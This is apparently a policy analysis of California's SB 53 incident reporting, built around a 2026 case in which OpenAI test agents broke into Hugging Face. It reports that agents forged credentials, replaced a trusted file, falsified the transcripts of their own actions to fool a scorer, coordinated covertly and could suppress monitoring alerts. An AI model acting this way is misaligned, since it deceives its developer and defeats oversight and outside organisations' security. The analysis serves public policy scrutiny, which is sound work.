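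The clause on catastrophic harm comes a little closer to covering the intrusion. The agents did two things on its list of dangerous conduct, an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of their developer's control. But the harm appears too small. Hugging Face replaced credentials, rebuilt compromised machines and hired forensic specialists, and nothing suggests that this cost close to $1 billion. On the looser reading of the clause, the actual harm does not matter as long as the risk was catastrophic. An advocate could argue that Hugging Face is an unusually dangerous place to lose control of a hacking model, because so many companies download models and software from it. But Hugging Face checked its software packages and found them clean, and it saw no sign of tampering with its public models. This argument seems weak, because the intrusion did not cause the kind of harm that would have made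 the risk catastrophic.

The deception clause is the strongest candidate. It concerns what a model does to its own developer, so the relevant events happened inside OpenAI, and they received less attention than the attack on Hugging Face. Agents forged administrator credentials, which OpenAI's systems accepted, and created administrator accounts for themselves. They also replaced a trusted file with their own file of the same name, although OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload used the replacement.

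Wijk and colleagues also reported a finding that bears even more directly on the law. Agents worked out how to falsify the transcripts OpenAI keeps of their actions, making a transcript show one command when they had run another. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained this kind of falsification.

There are three good objections to calling this a critical safety incident. The investigators found that the agents' stated reasons for tampering always concerned the automated scorer, never a human, and that all the falsification they saw was on a small scale. The agents were also wrong to think that OpenAI's scorer checked how they had reached their answers. But the clause protects a developer's controls and monitoring, which at an AI company are largely software. If fooling software did not count, a developer that automated all its oversight would have almost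 nothing to report. The forged credentials are even harder to dismiss, because forging a credential deceives the developer even if only software is fooled.

The second objection is that this happened in a test. KQED reported that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception. ExploitGym is designed to elicit hacking of an assigned target, and OpenAI wrote that the agents were not doing the task as it had intended. OpenAI could reply that forging credentials is part of hacking, so the test was designed to elicit it. That reply is weaker for the transcripts, because the test does not measure whether agents falsify its record.

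The last objection is the strongest. The deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could point out that it had switched off protections that its customers' versions have. In a later experiment, it found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. It also called the episode an outlier. But OpenAI called the event unprecedented too, and it delayed its largest training runs in response, which would make it somewhat harder to argue that the event showed no material increase in risk.

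The official reading is therefore right about three clauses and doubtful about the fourth. OpenAI probably should have reported the deception, because the Legislature instructed that the law be read liberally, but a company that decided otherwise would have had a reasonable defence. Snow spoke 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their findings about the transcripts, and may not have known of them. Pho's article, which appeared two weeks after those findings, does not suggest that Cal OES had reconsidered.

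Scott Wiener did not offer Pho the argument from deception. He said that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

Cal OES may still have received some information about the intrusion under SB 53. On 28 July, OpenAI said that its safety committee and an internal advisory group would review the findings under its published safety framework. If that review assessed the catastrophic risk from using such models inside the company, OpenAI must send Cal OES a summary of the assessment, unless it argues that testing a model does not count as using it.

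### The intrusions at Anthropic and Meta

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed the three intrusions it had found in its own test logs. Kyla Guru told the hearing that the models had not broken out of anything. An outside firm running the tests had left the internet connection open, although the instructions told the model it had none. The real organisations affected had names very similar to the ones used as examples in the test.

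This is a much weaker case for a report than OpenAI's. Nobody was hurt, and Guru described no attempt by a model to hide what it was doing from Anthropic. One of the models was not a frontier model, so its part would have fallen outside the definition even if somebody had been injured. Researchers may learn more from the case than its legal status suggests, because a simple misunderstanding between a company and its contractor was enough to cause three real intrusions.

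Less is public about Meta's case. The Next Web reports that Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days of the others, and Mission Local says a Meta system gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' production systems. On that description, only the deception clause could apply, and only if the system had deceived Meta itself. Pho concluded that SB 53 covered none of these cases.

### How outsiders found out

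Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it told its users that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. The company did not know whose model was responsible, but thought the attacker might be using an openly released model or a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed.

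Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. The table counts days from 11 July, when agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems. The last row shows the regular public output that would have followed if the event had been reportable.

| Published | Days | Source | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | 5 | Hugging Face | An AI agent system had broken in and taken credentials and internal data; its developer was unknown |
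| 21 July | 10 | OpenAI | The agents were OpenAI's, on a hacking test with reduced safeguards |
| By 28 July | 17 | Hugging Face's post-mortem; update from OpenAI | Course of the attack; the agents had also used accounts on four other services |
| 5 August | 25 | OpenAI's talk at Black Hat, a security conference | Agents had coordinated on a message board, misbehaved earlier in training, and later attacked OpenAI's own network |
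| 26 August | 46 | OpenAI | Detailed dates, the missed warnings, OpenAI's explanation and its planned changes |
| 26 August | 46 | Wijk and colleagues | Number of agents, their stated reasoning, and the falsified transcripts |
| 1 January 2027 at the earliest | 174 | Cal OES's annual incident report | Anonymized information about one incident |

The early accounts were accurate in outline but gave little sense of the scale. Before the August reports, people had pictured one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). In its first statement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The later timeline shows that the team did so three days after Hugging Face went public, and that the alert concerned OpenAI's own network.

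Hugging Face's post-mortem gave outsiders a second view of the evidence. It was valuable because it drew on the victim's records, which OpenAI did not control, although OpenAI contributed to the analysis. The log contained about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do, with some caution.

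The investigation by Wijk and colleagues gave researchers the most new evidence about why the agents behaved as they did. The three investigators took no payment, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They also saw nonpublic material, such as the agents' private reasoning, and could check OpenAI's interpretation against it.

The investigators' independence had limits. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked for the review and confined it to 7 to 13 July. The investigators list a scope starting on 26 June, but say they concentrated on the shorter period. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators stated at the top of their report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. This is a useful safeguard because readers can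 see where they disagreed with the company. They did not read OpenAI's technical report before it came out or check its claims.

According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were, or how effectively it had investigated and repaired them. An assessor can therefore rely on their account of the agents more than on anyone's account of the company. OpenAI is the main source on what its staff knew in May and June and why they let the tests continue.

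### What a report to the state would have added

If OpenAI had treated the deception as reportable, Cal OES would have received a report with the four required items by early August. Outsiders already knew most of them from OpenAI's 21 July announcement. The report would have come three weeks before OpenAI finished its technical report, and the company would have had no duty to amend it, so the state's file might have described a far smaller event than the one researchers know about.

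The annual incident report would then have included some information about one incident, with the company's name removed. Everyone would have recognised the incident anyway, so removing the name would have protected nobody. Cal OES might still have left out the details that made the case interesting, to keep the company anonymous. A scientist who wanted to understand how agents came to cooperate would have learned nothing from the annual report beyond what was already public in August.

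A report to the state would have had to include one new piece of information, OpenAI's explanation of why the event qualified as a critical safety incident. If Cal OES had published even a summary of that explanation, other developers would have seen what "materially increased catastrophic risk" means in a real case. Without a report, the phrase still has no public example. A report would also have made OpenAI's account of the event subject to SB 53's ban on misleading statements from the start, with a possible penalty for violations.

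For events that nobody publishes, however, even one line in an annual report would tell outsiders more than they could otherwise expect to learn, but only if the event fitted one of the four clauses. In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face and created a repository there. OpenAI found no link between this and the July attack, and outsiders got a full account only on 26 August, about three months later. Mission Local also mentions a Reuters report from early September that connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

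### What voluntary disclosure depended on

Hugging Face noticed the attack and chose to disclose it, publishing three days after the intrusion ended and before it knew who was responsible. KQED pointed out that no law required AI companies to tell the public about such events, although California does require hacked companies to reveal data breaches. A smaller victim, or one more worried about its reputation, might have fixed its servers without telling anyone.

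OpenAI connected the two events partly by chance. The alert on 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI says these agents played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored on another company's service. When they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, they learned that it had already revoked some during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail.

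If the agents had stopped after Hugging Face, OpenAI might not have found out on its own for some time. The monitors it uses to read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

Once Hugging Face had gone public, OpenAI had little to gain from silence. Hugging Face's investigation had found the network name of OpenAI's download service, so it might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway. This does not show that OpenAI would otherwise have kept quiet, and it published much more than it had to, including evidence that its staff had missed warnings. But the public learned of the July attack within days and of the May episodes only after months. Only the July attack had a victim that had already gone public.

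Companies also chose whom else to inform. Lindsay said OpenAI had begun sharing lessons about safe testing with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutes. SB 53 does not list the British institute among the bodies to which Cal OES may send a report, so OpenAI's voluntary sharing reached an outside assessor that a report under the law could not. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records but had little success, according to Mission Local.

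Nobody outside the companies can say how many similar events remain unknown. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had documented dozens of other incidents of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reported soon after the intrusion. METR urged companies to keep systematic logs of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. That would depend on the companies' consent. Hugging Face's chief executive went further on 3 August, calling for AI companies to be legally forced to disclose attacks by their agents.

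## August to December 2026: proposals to widen reporting, and the state's lawsuit

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August 2026, eighteen days after Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure. It was the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to the law, according to The Next Web. Newsom's advisers proposed much larger changes in November, two days after the Attorney General sued OpenAI over the intrusion. By early December none of the proposals had become law, but the lawsuit had given outsiders a count of how often one developer had lost control of its agents, which they had never had from Cal OES.

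### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's global affairs team asked in a LinkedIn post for a duty to monitor "frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, to stop models from bypassing a company's internal controls.

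OpenAI's definition of a serious incident would cover the Hugging Face intrusion, in which agents broke into another company's servers and copied private code. It sets no minimum amount of harm, and a failed attempt might also count, because the conduct only has to be capable of defeating the controls. The definition is still narrow. It would not cover a model that shut down a hospital's booking system without exposing any records, or an agent that attacked only its developer's own network or falsified the transcripts of its own actions. OpenAI's second request concerns internal controls, but it is for better protection and does not cover recording failures.

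The request is also for monitoring, which is different from reporting. Monitoring would help, since a company can report only what it discovers. But Cal OES would receive reports of these events only if lawmakers also added them to the definition of a critical safety incident. Neither of OpenAI's requests would change the Public Records Act exemption, so researchers would not benefit directly.

Some of the criticism was about OpenAI's record. The company opposed SB 1047 in 2024, although Engadget writes that the bill was SB 53. Its position on SB 53 is disputed. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, an attorney at Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, alleged that OpenAI had asked Newsom to waive the requirements for any company that worked with the federal government on AI evaluations. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented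 on how to harmonize it with other standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The Next Web reports that OpenAI did not support the bill until Newsom had signed it.

Calvin found OpenAI's new position on SB 53 "a little funny" but welcomed the specific request. The idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, he wrote, so it helps for them to hear it from OpenAI. This seems right, and it matters more than OpenAI's motives, because the July attack came mostly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI, was more critical, noting that less than a year earlier some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

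Politico could not get Newsom's office or Wiener's to comment on the request. Wiener still maintained publicly that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. Anthropic, which had supported SB 53 in 2025, had not asked for amendments when OpenAI did. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, a much broader issue than what companies should tell Cal OES.

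### Two new laws on auditing

OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and the change did not pass. Newsom signed two other AI safety bills around that time. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, as a framework for independent audits that can check whether AI models comply with state law. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

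CBS News mentions no change to incident reporting or to the confidentiality of the reports. Newsom was still asking for proposals to change the reporting definition after he signed both bills, which is stronger evidence that it stayed the same. The audits could affect reporting indirectly, because an auditor checking a company's compliance with SB 53 might look at its incident logs and ask why it never reported one of the events in them. Nobody outside the company can do that now. SB 813 probably does not compel any company to let an auditor in, though, because Newsom's advisers later recommended making independent testing compulsory.

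### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

On 18 September, four weeks after OpenAI's request, Newsom issued an executive order directing the Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES and convene experts, who would have two months to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. He asked for ways to place independent verifiers inside AI companies to check their safety frameworks and risk assessments, and for ways to require a "kill switch" for frontier models. He also asked for an updated definition of critical safety incidents that would include "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack" (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026).

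CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that some of this came from the bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024. It also explained why reformers wanted a lower bar, listing death, injury and the "materialization of a catastrophic risk" as the events companies must now report. Like much of the commentary on the July attack, the list leaves out deception of the developer. This omission has shaped the debate, with reformers concentrating on adding a new kind of incident. The existing clause closest to the July events still depends on the undefined phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the Legislature could clarify at the same time.

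The experts' recommendations came out on 18 November. The group included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, Rob Reich of Stanford and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they proposed that the state expand safety incident reporting and set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. They also proposed that the state be able to order a model shut down in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors, and that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their own models.

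The hardest part will be defining a loss of control. A broad definition might include every test in which an agent reached a website it was not supposed to reach, and produce the uninformative reports that Bommasani and colleagues warned about. A narrow definition written around the Hugging Face attack would miss later incidents of a different kind. One solution would be to require a short log entry for every loss of control and a full report only for those that reached an outside system. Researchers would then get a usable count even if most entries were dull.

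Random Lengths News lists no recommendation to let more people read the reports. Verifiers working inside a company would see much more than Cal OES does, but outside researchers would benefit only if the verifiers could publish their findings.

None of the package had become law by 7 December, when legislators were due back in Sacramento. Wiblin, whose newsletter *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* campaigns for the plan, thought it had a good chance of passing. Newsom favours it, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has pledged to follow through. The speaker of the Assembly has called AI safety a top priority, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses. This is reasonable evidence that some law will pass, but legislators cut SB 53's reporting rules heavily in its last weeks and could do the same to this package.

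SB 53 inspired laws in other states, including New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. According to The Next Web, both have stronger requirements than SB 53 and OpenAI's backing. New York's legislature originally chose a reporting deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. A shorter deadline would warn officials sooner, but researchers have more to gain from rules about who receives a report and whether anyone may publish it. A company that operates in all three states might have to report an event in one but not another, which would make the states' totals hard to combine.

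### Trust, and the missing means to verify

The Carnegie Endowment published its study of how to implement SB 53 on 10 November. Its contributors, led by Scott Singer and including Ziosi and Stephen Clare, describe the law as a way out of the "evidence dilemma" that the International AI Safety Report, which Clare also worked on, had described. In their view, companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, while public bodies verify their claims.

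Their first piece of advice on incidents is to make sure the government receives enough information about the serious ones. They warn that California's early choices about triage will shape how it manages AI risks for years. They also expect many governments to want a report when a model does serious harm "within their borders". Under SB 53, the reports go to California, and foreign governments are not among the permitted readers. If an American company's AI agent broke into a foreign ministry, that country would have to rely on the company, its own investigators or a U.S. federal agency willing to help.

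The study describes SB 53 as a source of evidence for future federal and California policy. That is hard to reconcile with the secrecy rules, because scientists who advise governments cannot use evidence that only a few officials may read.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law gives the state no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Events in 2026 have mostly supported this criticism. Cal OES can review what companies send, but the known failures came to light through victims, companies and outside researchers.

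One such check came from the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, which alleged in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). In its published framework, OpenAI promises to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no tiers in the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, the company's newest model at the time. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied and pointed to evaluations under a separate internal framework. The Midas Project replied that the other framework does not assess loss of control.

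No court has decided who is right. The watchdog could make the accusation only because it could compare the promise with the model documents, which were both public. No watchdog could make such a comparison if a company sent Cal OES a summary that ignored its own framework, or sent nothing.

### Could Washington end the channel?

Congress could end California's reporting system by passing a law that overrides SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) counts three federal attempts to stop states regulating AI, all of which Bonta opposed. Wiblin reported that people in Washington considered pre-emption "basically off the table" in the session after the November elections, and he doubted the new Congress would have the votes for it. He favours state regulation and cites no vote counts, so this is informed opinion. He thought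 a court challenge to California's rules was the bigger risk. A company would probably challenge the proposed shutdown orders and computing caps before it challenged a duty to file a confidential form.

The longer-term danger to the channel may come from a federal law that replaces it. OpenAI openly hopes for one through what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, wants mandatory national safety rules and expects an opportunity to pass them when the new Congress arrives in early 2027. Such a law could be better for researchers if it required reports to be published. But if it sent confidential reports to a federal agency and barred states from collecting their own, California would have no incidents to count in its annual report.

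### The lawsuit of 16 November

State attorneys general began pursuing OpenAI soon after the intrusion. Fifteen of them wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August, and Alabama followed with a subpoena that reused parts of the letter, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. In the subpoena, Alabama asks for the names of employees who had raised safety concerns. It identifies the intrusion partly by citing OpenAI's and Hugging Face's web pages as they appeared on particular days in August.

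Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the end of that month. On 16 November he sued OpenAI's non-profit foundation and operating company in San Francisco Superior Court. This was the first suit by a state over the agents' cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. A public interest law non-profit had sued in September, claiming that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control before the attack, according to Atkins (2026), *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

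Bonta makes two legal claims:

- **Unfair competition.** California law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission.
- **Public nuisance.** This is conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

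The state wants court orders changing OpenAI's conduct, the return of money gained unfairly, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. The total could be much higher if the court counted every misleading statement, but for a company of OpenAI's size the court orders would matter more.

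Neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs of the complaint cite SB 53. This fits Cal OES's view that OpenAI had no duty to report the intrusion. The omission is still a little surprising, because California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, and a large developer that breaks its published framework violates SB 53. To prove that violation, he would have to show that the policies were part of the framework, which the older laws don't require. The unfair competition law also covers "unlawful" practices, so the state could still argue that a breach of SB 53 was one of them.

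OpenAI denies the central accusation. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand its models' misbehaviour, including publishing technical and independent reports. He also denied that OpenAI had stonewalled the Attorney General's office, saying it had briefed the office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026).

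No court has tested the state's allegations, and at least one detail differs from OpenAI's published timeline. Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In the timeline, OpenAI first traced the attack to its own agents and then told Hugging Face. Bonta's claim remains unsettled because the state may have had a different account from the company or may have misread the public one.

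### More than 80 losses of control

Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. OpenAI's reply, as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, neither disputes nor explains the figure.

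The figure of 80 is hard to interpret. IBTimes UK cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 cyberattacks. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which suggests that the count is of events rather than agents, since about 700 agents took part in that attack. Some of the others may be as minor as an agent opening a web page it should not have been able to reach. At least one sounds serious. In June, OpenAI's agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, and Myrow identifies the target as a health statistics portal. The opening of the complaint does not date the 80 cases or define a loss of control, so nobody can work out a rate or compare OpenAI with another developer.

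SB 53 would probably have required reports on very few of these events, because no public account of them describes an injury. Unless some of them involved deception that met the law's test, developers did not have to report any to Cal OES. A developer could therefore have lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and fully complied with the reporting rules without adding anything to the annual incident report.

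| | Reports to Cal OES | Bonta's investigation and lawsuit | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Those that meet one of four narrow definitions | Any that bear on the state's case | Those the company chooses |
| Companies covered | All frontier developers | OpenAI | Any that volunteer |
| Power to demand more | None stated in SB 53 | Subpoenas, then exchange of evidence in court | None |
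| Public by early December 2026 | No figures | More than 80 losses of control, with a few examples | Detailed accounts of some incidents |
| Main weakness | Secrecy and a high threshold | Untested allegations against one company | Often weeks or months late |

On the evidence so far, outsiders have learned more from the investigation than from the reporting channel. Officials with the power to demand answers obtained a number that OpenAI had not published and put it in a public court file. But Bonta chose what to include in order to win a case, and he says the picture is incomplete. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. His office says that the attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", as quoted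 in Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suspicion is fair when a company won't answer detailed questions, but it is not evidence of more attacks.

Voluntary disclosure has also grown. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", a far lower threshold than SB 53's. But Reuters reports that OpenAI and other companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

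The lawsuit could make companies more guarded. Bonta used OpenAI's disclosures against it, including its October statement that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and lawyers at other companies will have noticed. But withholding information also carries legal risk, since one of the suit's main complaints is that OpenAI withheld the full list of incidents. A clear legal duty to publish would remove much of this difficulty, because a company would gain little by withholding what the law required it to disclose.

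The next stage of the case could produce much better evidence. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the exchange of documents and testimony before trial might generate "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". Myrow, who has covered many cases against Silicon Valley companies, agreed that lawsuits can reveal what companies keep secret, provided the two sides don't settle first. Even without a settlement, a judge may seal the most technical documents, the ones researchers would most want to read.

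## January 2027 onward: the first annual report and the assessors' timetables

Bonta's count of more than 80 losses of control came from a lawsuit that could last for years or end in a settlement. The annual report is the only regular public output of SB 53's incident reporting, and the first is due on 1 January 2027. Researchers will be able to read it without a subpoena or permission, but they will learn of many incidents months late and without most of the detail.

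### What the report must contain and leave out

Section 22757.13(g), which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires Cal OES to produce "anonymized and aggregated information about critical safety incidents" that it has reviewed since the preceding report. The first report has no predecessor, so it will presumably cover everything since SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

The annual report covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. The agency must review reports from developers but may ignore those from the public, so an incident that only a member of the public reported might never appear. SB 53 also sets no deadline for reviews, so an incident reported in a busy December could slip into the following year's edition. If Cal OES decides that a reported event was not a critical safety incident, it need not mention the filing. That is a pity, because outsiders could use the number of rejected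 filings to see how much the definition excludes.

The Legislature did not explain whose identity the word "anonymized" protects. CalMatters (2025) took it to cover the AI models, and said the report might still clarify how far AI can attack infrastructure or act without human direction. Cal OES will probably read the word the same way, since naming a model would reveal its developer. SB 53 sets no minimum amount of detail, so a report containing only a few totals might comply.

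Cal OES must also leave out any information that would compromise:

- a frontier developer's trade secrets;
- a frontier developer's cybersecurity;
- public safety;
- the national security of the United States.

The annual report must also omit anything that another state or federal law prohibits it from including. These limits are stricter than the rule for sending a single incident report to the Legislature or a federal agency, which only requires officials to consider such risks. But "would compromise" is a fairly demanding test. An account of how a model escaped through a flaw that the company fixed eight months earlier, for example, is unlikely to meet it. A cautious agency may still cut more than the law requires. Outsiders will find this hard to notice because Cal OES, unlike a company that redacts its published safety documents, doesn't have to describe what it removed and why.

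### How the report becomes public

Cal OES must send the report to the Governor and, under section 9795 of the Government Code, to the Legislature. SB 53 does not separately require the agency to put it online, but it should still become public. The Public Records Act exemption covers the documents that companies and employees submit, not Cal OES's own annual report, so anyone can request a copy. Cal OES also has a web page for its reports to the Legislature, and the state keeps an online register with an entry for this one. The entry lists a due date every 1 January from 2027 to 2038 and has columns for the filing date, the title and a link.

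No part of the first report seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The register showed no filing in early August, the Cal OES page listed no SB 53 report later that month, and the coverage of Newsom's November proposals included no advance figures.

The report could also be late. SB 53 requires one "beginning January 1, 2027". An agency short of time might read that as permission to finish it later in the year, though the register lists the date as a deadline. January 1 is also a public holiday, a few days before Becerra replaces Newsom.

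### The Attorney General's parallel report

The Attorney General must also begin publishing annual summaries of what employees disclose under SB 53's whistleblower rules by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' guide, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. These summaries could include things that the Cal OES report cannot, because employees may report a danger before anyone is hurt, or a breach of the law such as a failure to send internal-use risk summaries.

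The first annual report on employee disclosures will be incomplete because employees can choose to tell a federal authority or a responsible colleague instead of the Attorney General. Protecting employees' confidentiality may also require removing more detail than protecting a company would, since an employer can easily recognise a member of a small safety team.

The California State Assembly analysis of July 2025 described a single annual summary, and splitting it between two offices creates a risk of double counting. If a company reports an incident to Cal OES and one of its engineers reports the same event to the Attorney General, the event may appear without a name in both documents, and readers could not tell whether there had been one event or two. The two offices could compare their files and say how many cases overlap, but SB 53 does not require this.

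### How long an incident waits

The wait depends mostly on the time of year. The table assumes that a developer uses its full 15 days, that Cal OES reviews the report promptly, and that each annual report comes out on 1 January.

| Developer discovers incident | Report due at Cal OES | First annual report that could include it | Days from discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 16 December 2026 | January 2027 | 31 |
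| 20 December 2026 | 4 January 2027 | January 2028 | 377 |
| 10 January 2027 | 25 January 2027 | January 2028 | 356 |
| 1 July 2027 | 16 July 2027 | January 2028 | 184 |

A company that discovered an incident on 20 December 2026 and reported it two days later might get it into the first report. It could lawfully wait until 4 January, though, and the public would then learn of the incident more than a year after the company did. If Cal OES had not finished its review by the end of 2027, the incident would first appear in the January 2029 report, just over two years after the company discovered it.

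If developers discover incidents evenly through the year, the average wait is about 198 days. By comparison, outsiders had detailed accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion within 46 days. These figures count from discovery, and a model may have been misbehaving for months by then.

A late annual report would shorten some of these waits. If the first edition came out in March 2027, Cal OES could cover any incident it had reviewed by then, including the one discovered on 10 January.

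The 48-hour deadline that Newsom's experts proposed would help with the incident of 20 December, but the one of 10 January would still wait almost a year. Publishing more often would help more. A report every three months would cut the average wait to about two months, even with the present 15-day deadline. SB 53 does not appear to forbid extra reports, though each would describe fewer incidents, making it easier to guess which company was involved.

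Corrections to incident reports may never appear in the annual report. If Cal OES counts an incident in January and the developer files an amended report in March, the next annual report need only cover incidents reviewed since January. Cal OES could treat the amendment as a new review or revise its old figures, but it has no clear duty to do either.

### When the assessors publish

The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026 (the International AI Safety Report (2026) press release). SB 53 had then been in effect for only a month, so the second edition could not have used anything from its incident reporting channel. The team had also published an interim update in October 2025, and wrote in an opinion piece about it that AI was advancing "far too fast for a single annual report", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview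 with the chair.

The date of a third edition does not seem to be public. The next summit in the series is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The new edition would come out in the spring or early summer if it is timed for that summit, as an earlier edition was for India's, or around February if it keeps to a yearly schedule.

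The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a week before OpenAI's agents reached the internet. On its *Preliminary Report* page, the panel calls the report the beginning of its work and promises shorter thematic briefs on fast-moving issues. According to a United Nations page, the panel must produce a report every year for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments and others. The next Dialogue is in New York in May 2027, and the United Nations (2026) press release describes the 2027 report as the panel's first comprehensive one.

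Neither body appears to have published its 2027 cut-off date for evidence, but writers have to stop accepting new material some time before publication so that others can review the text. The table assumes a two-month gap between cut-off and publication, and an annual incident report that arrives on time.

| Assessment | Publication | Latest annual incident report it could use |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, second edition | 3 February 2026 | None |
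| UN panel, preliminary report | 1 July 2026 | None |
| International AI Safety Report, third edition, if yearly | About February 2027 | None |
| UN panel, first comprehensive report | By May 2027 | January 2027 |
| International AI Safety Report, third edition, if timed for Geneva | By June 2027 | January 2027 |
| UN panel, following annual report, if again in May | By May 2028 | January 2028 |

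A third edition in February 2027 would therefore miss the first annual incident report by a few weeks. The incidents discovered on 20 December 2026 and 10 January 2027 would be too late for every assessment in the table except the last, which would come out more than 15 months after both discoveries. Interim updates and thematic briefs are meant for fast-moving events, but California's figures will come out only once a year. A brief published in October 2027 would have to rely on nine-month-old totals or on what companies, victims and journalists had published since.

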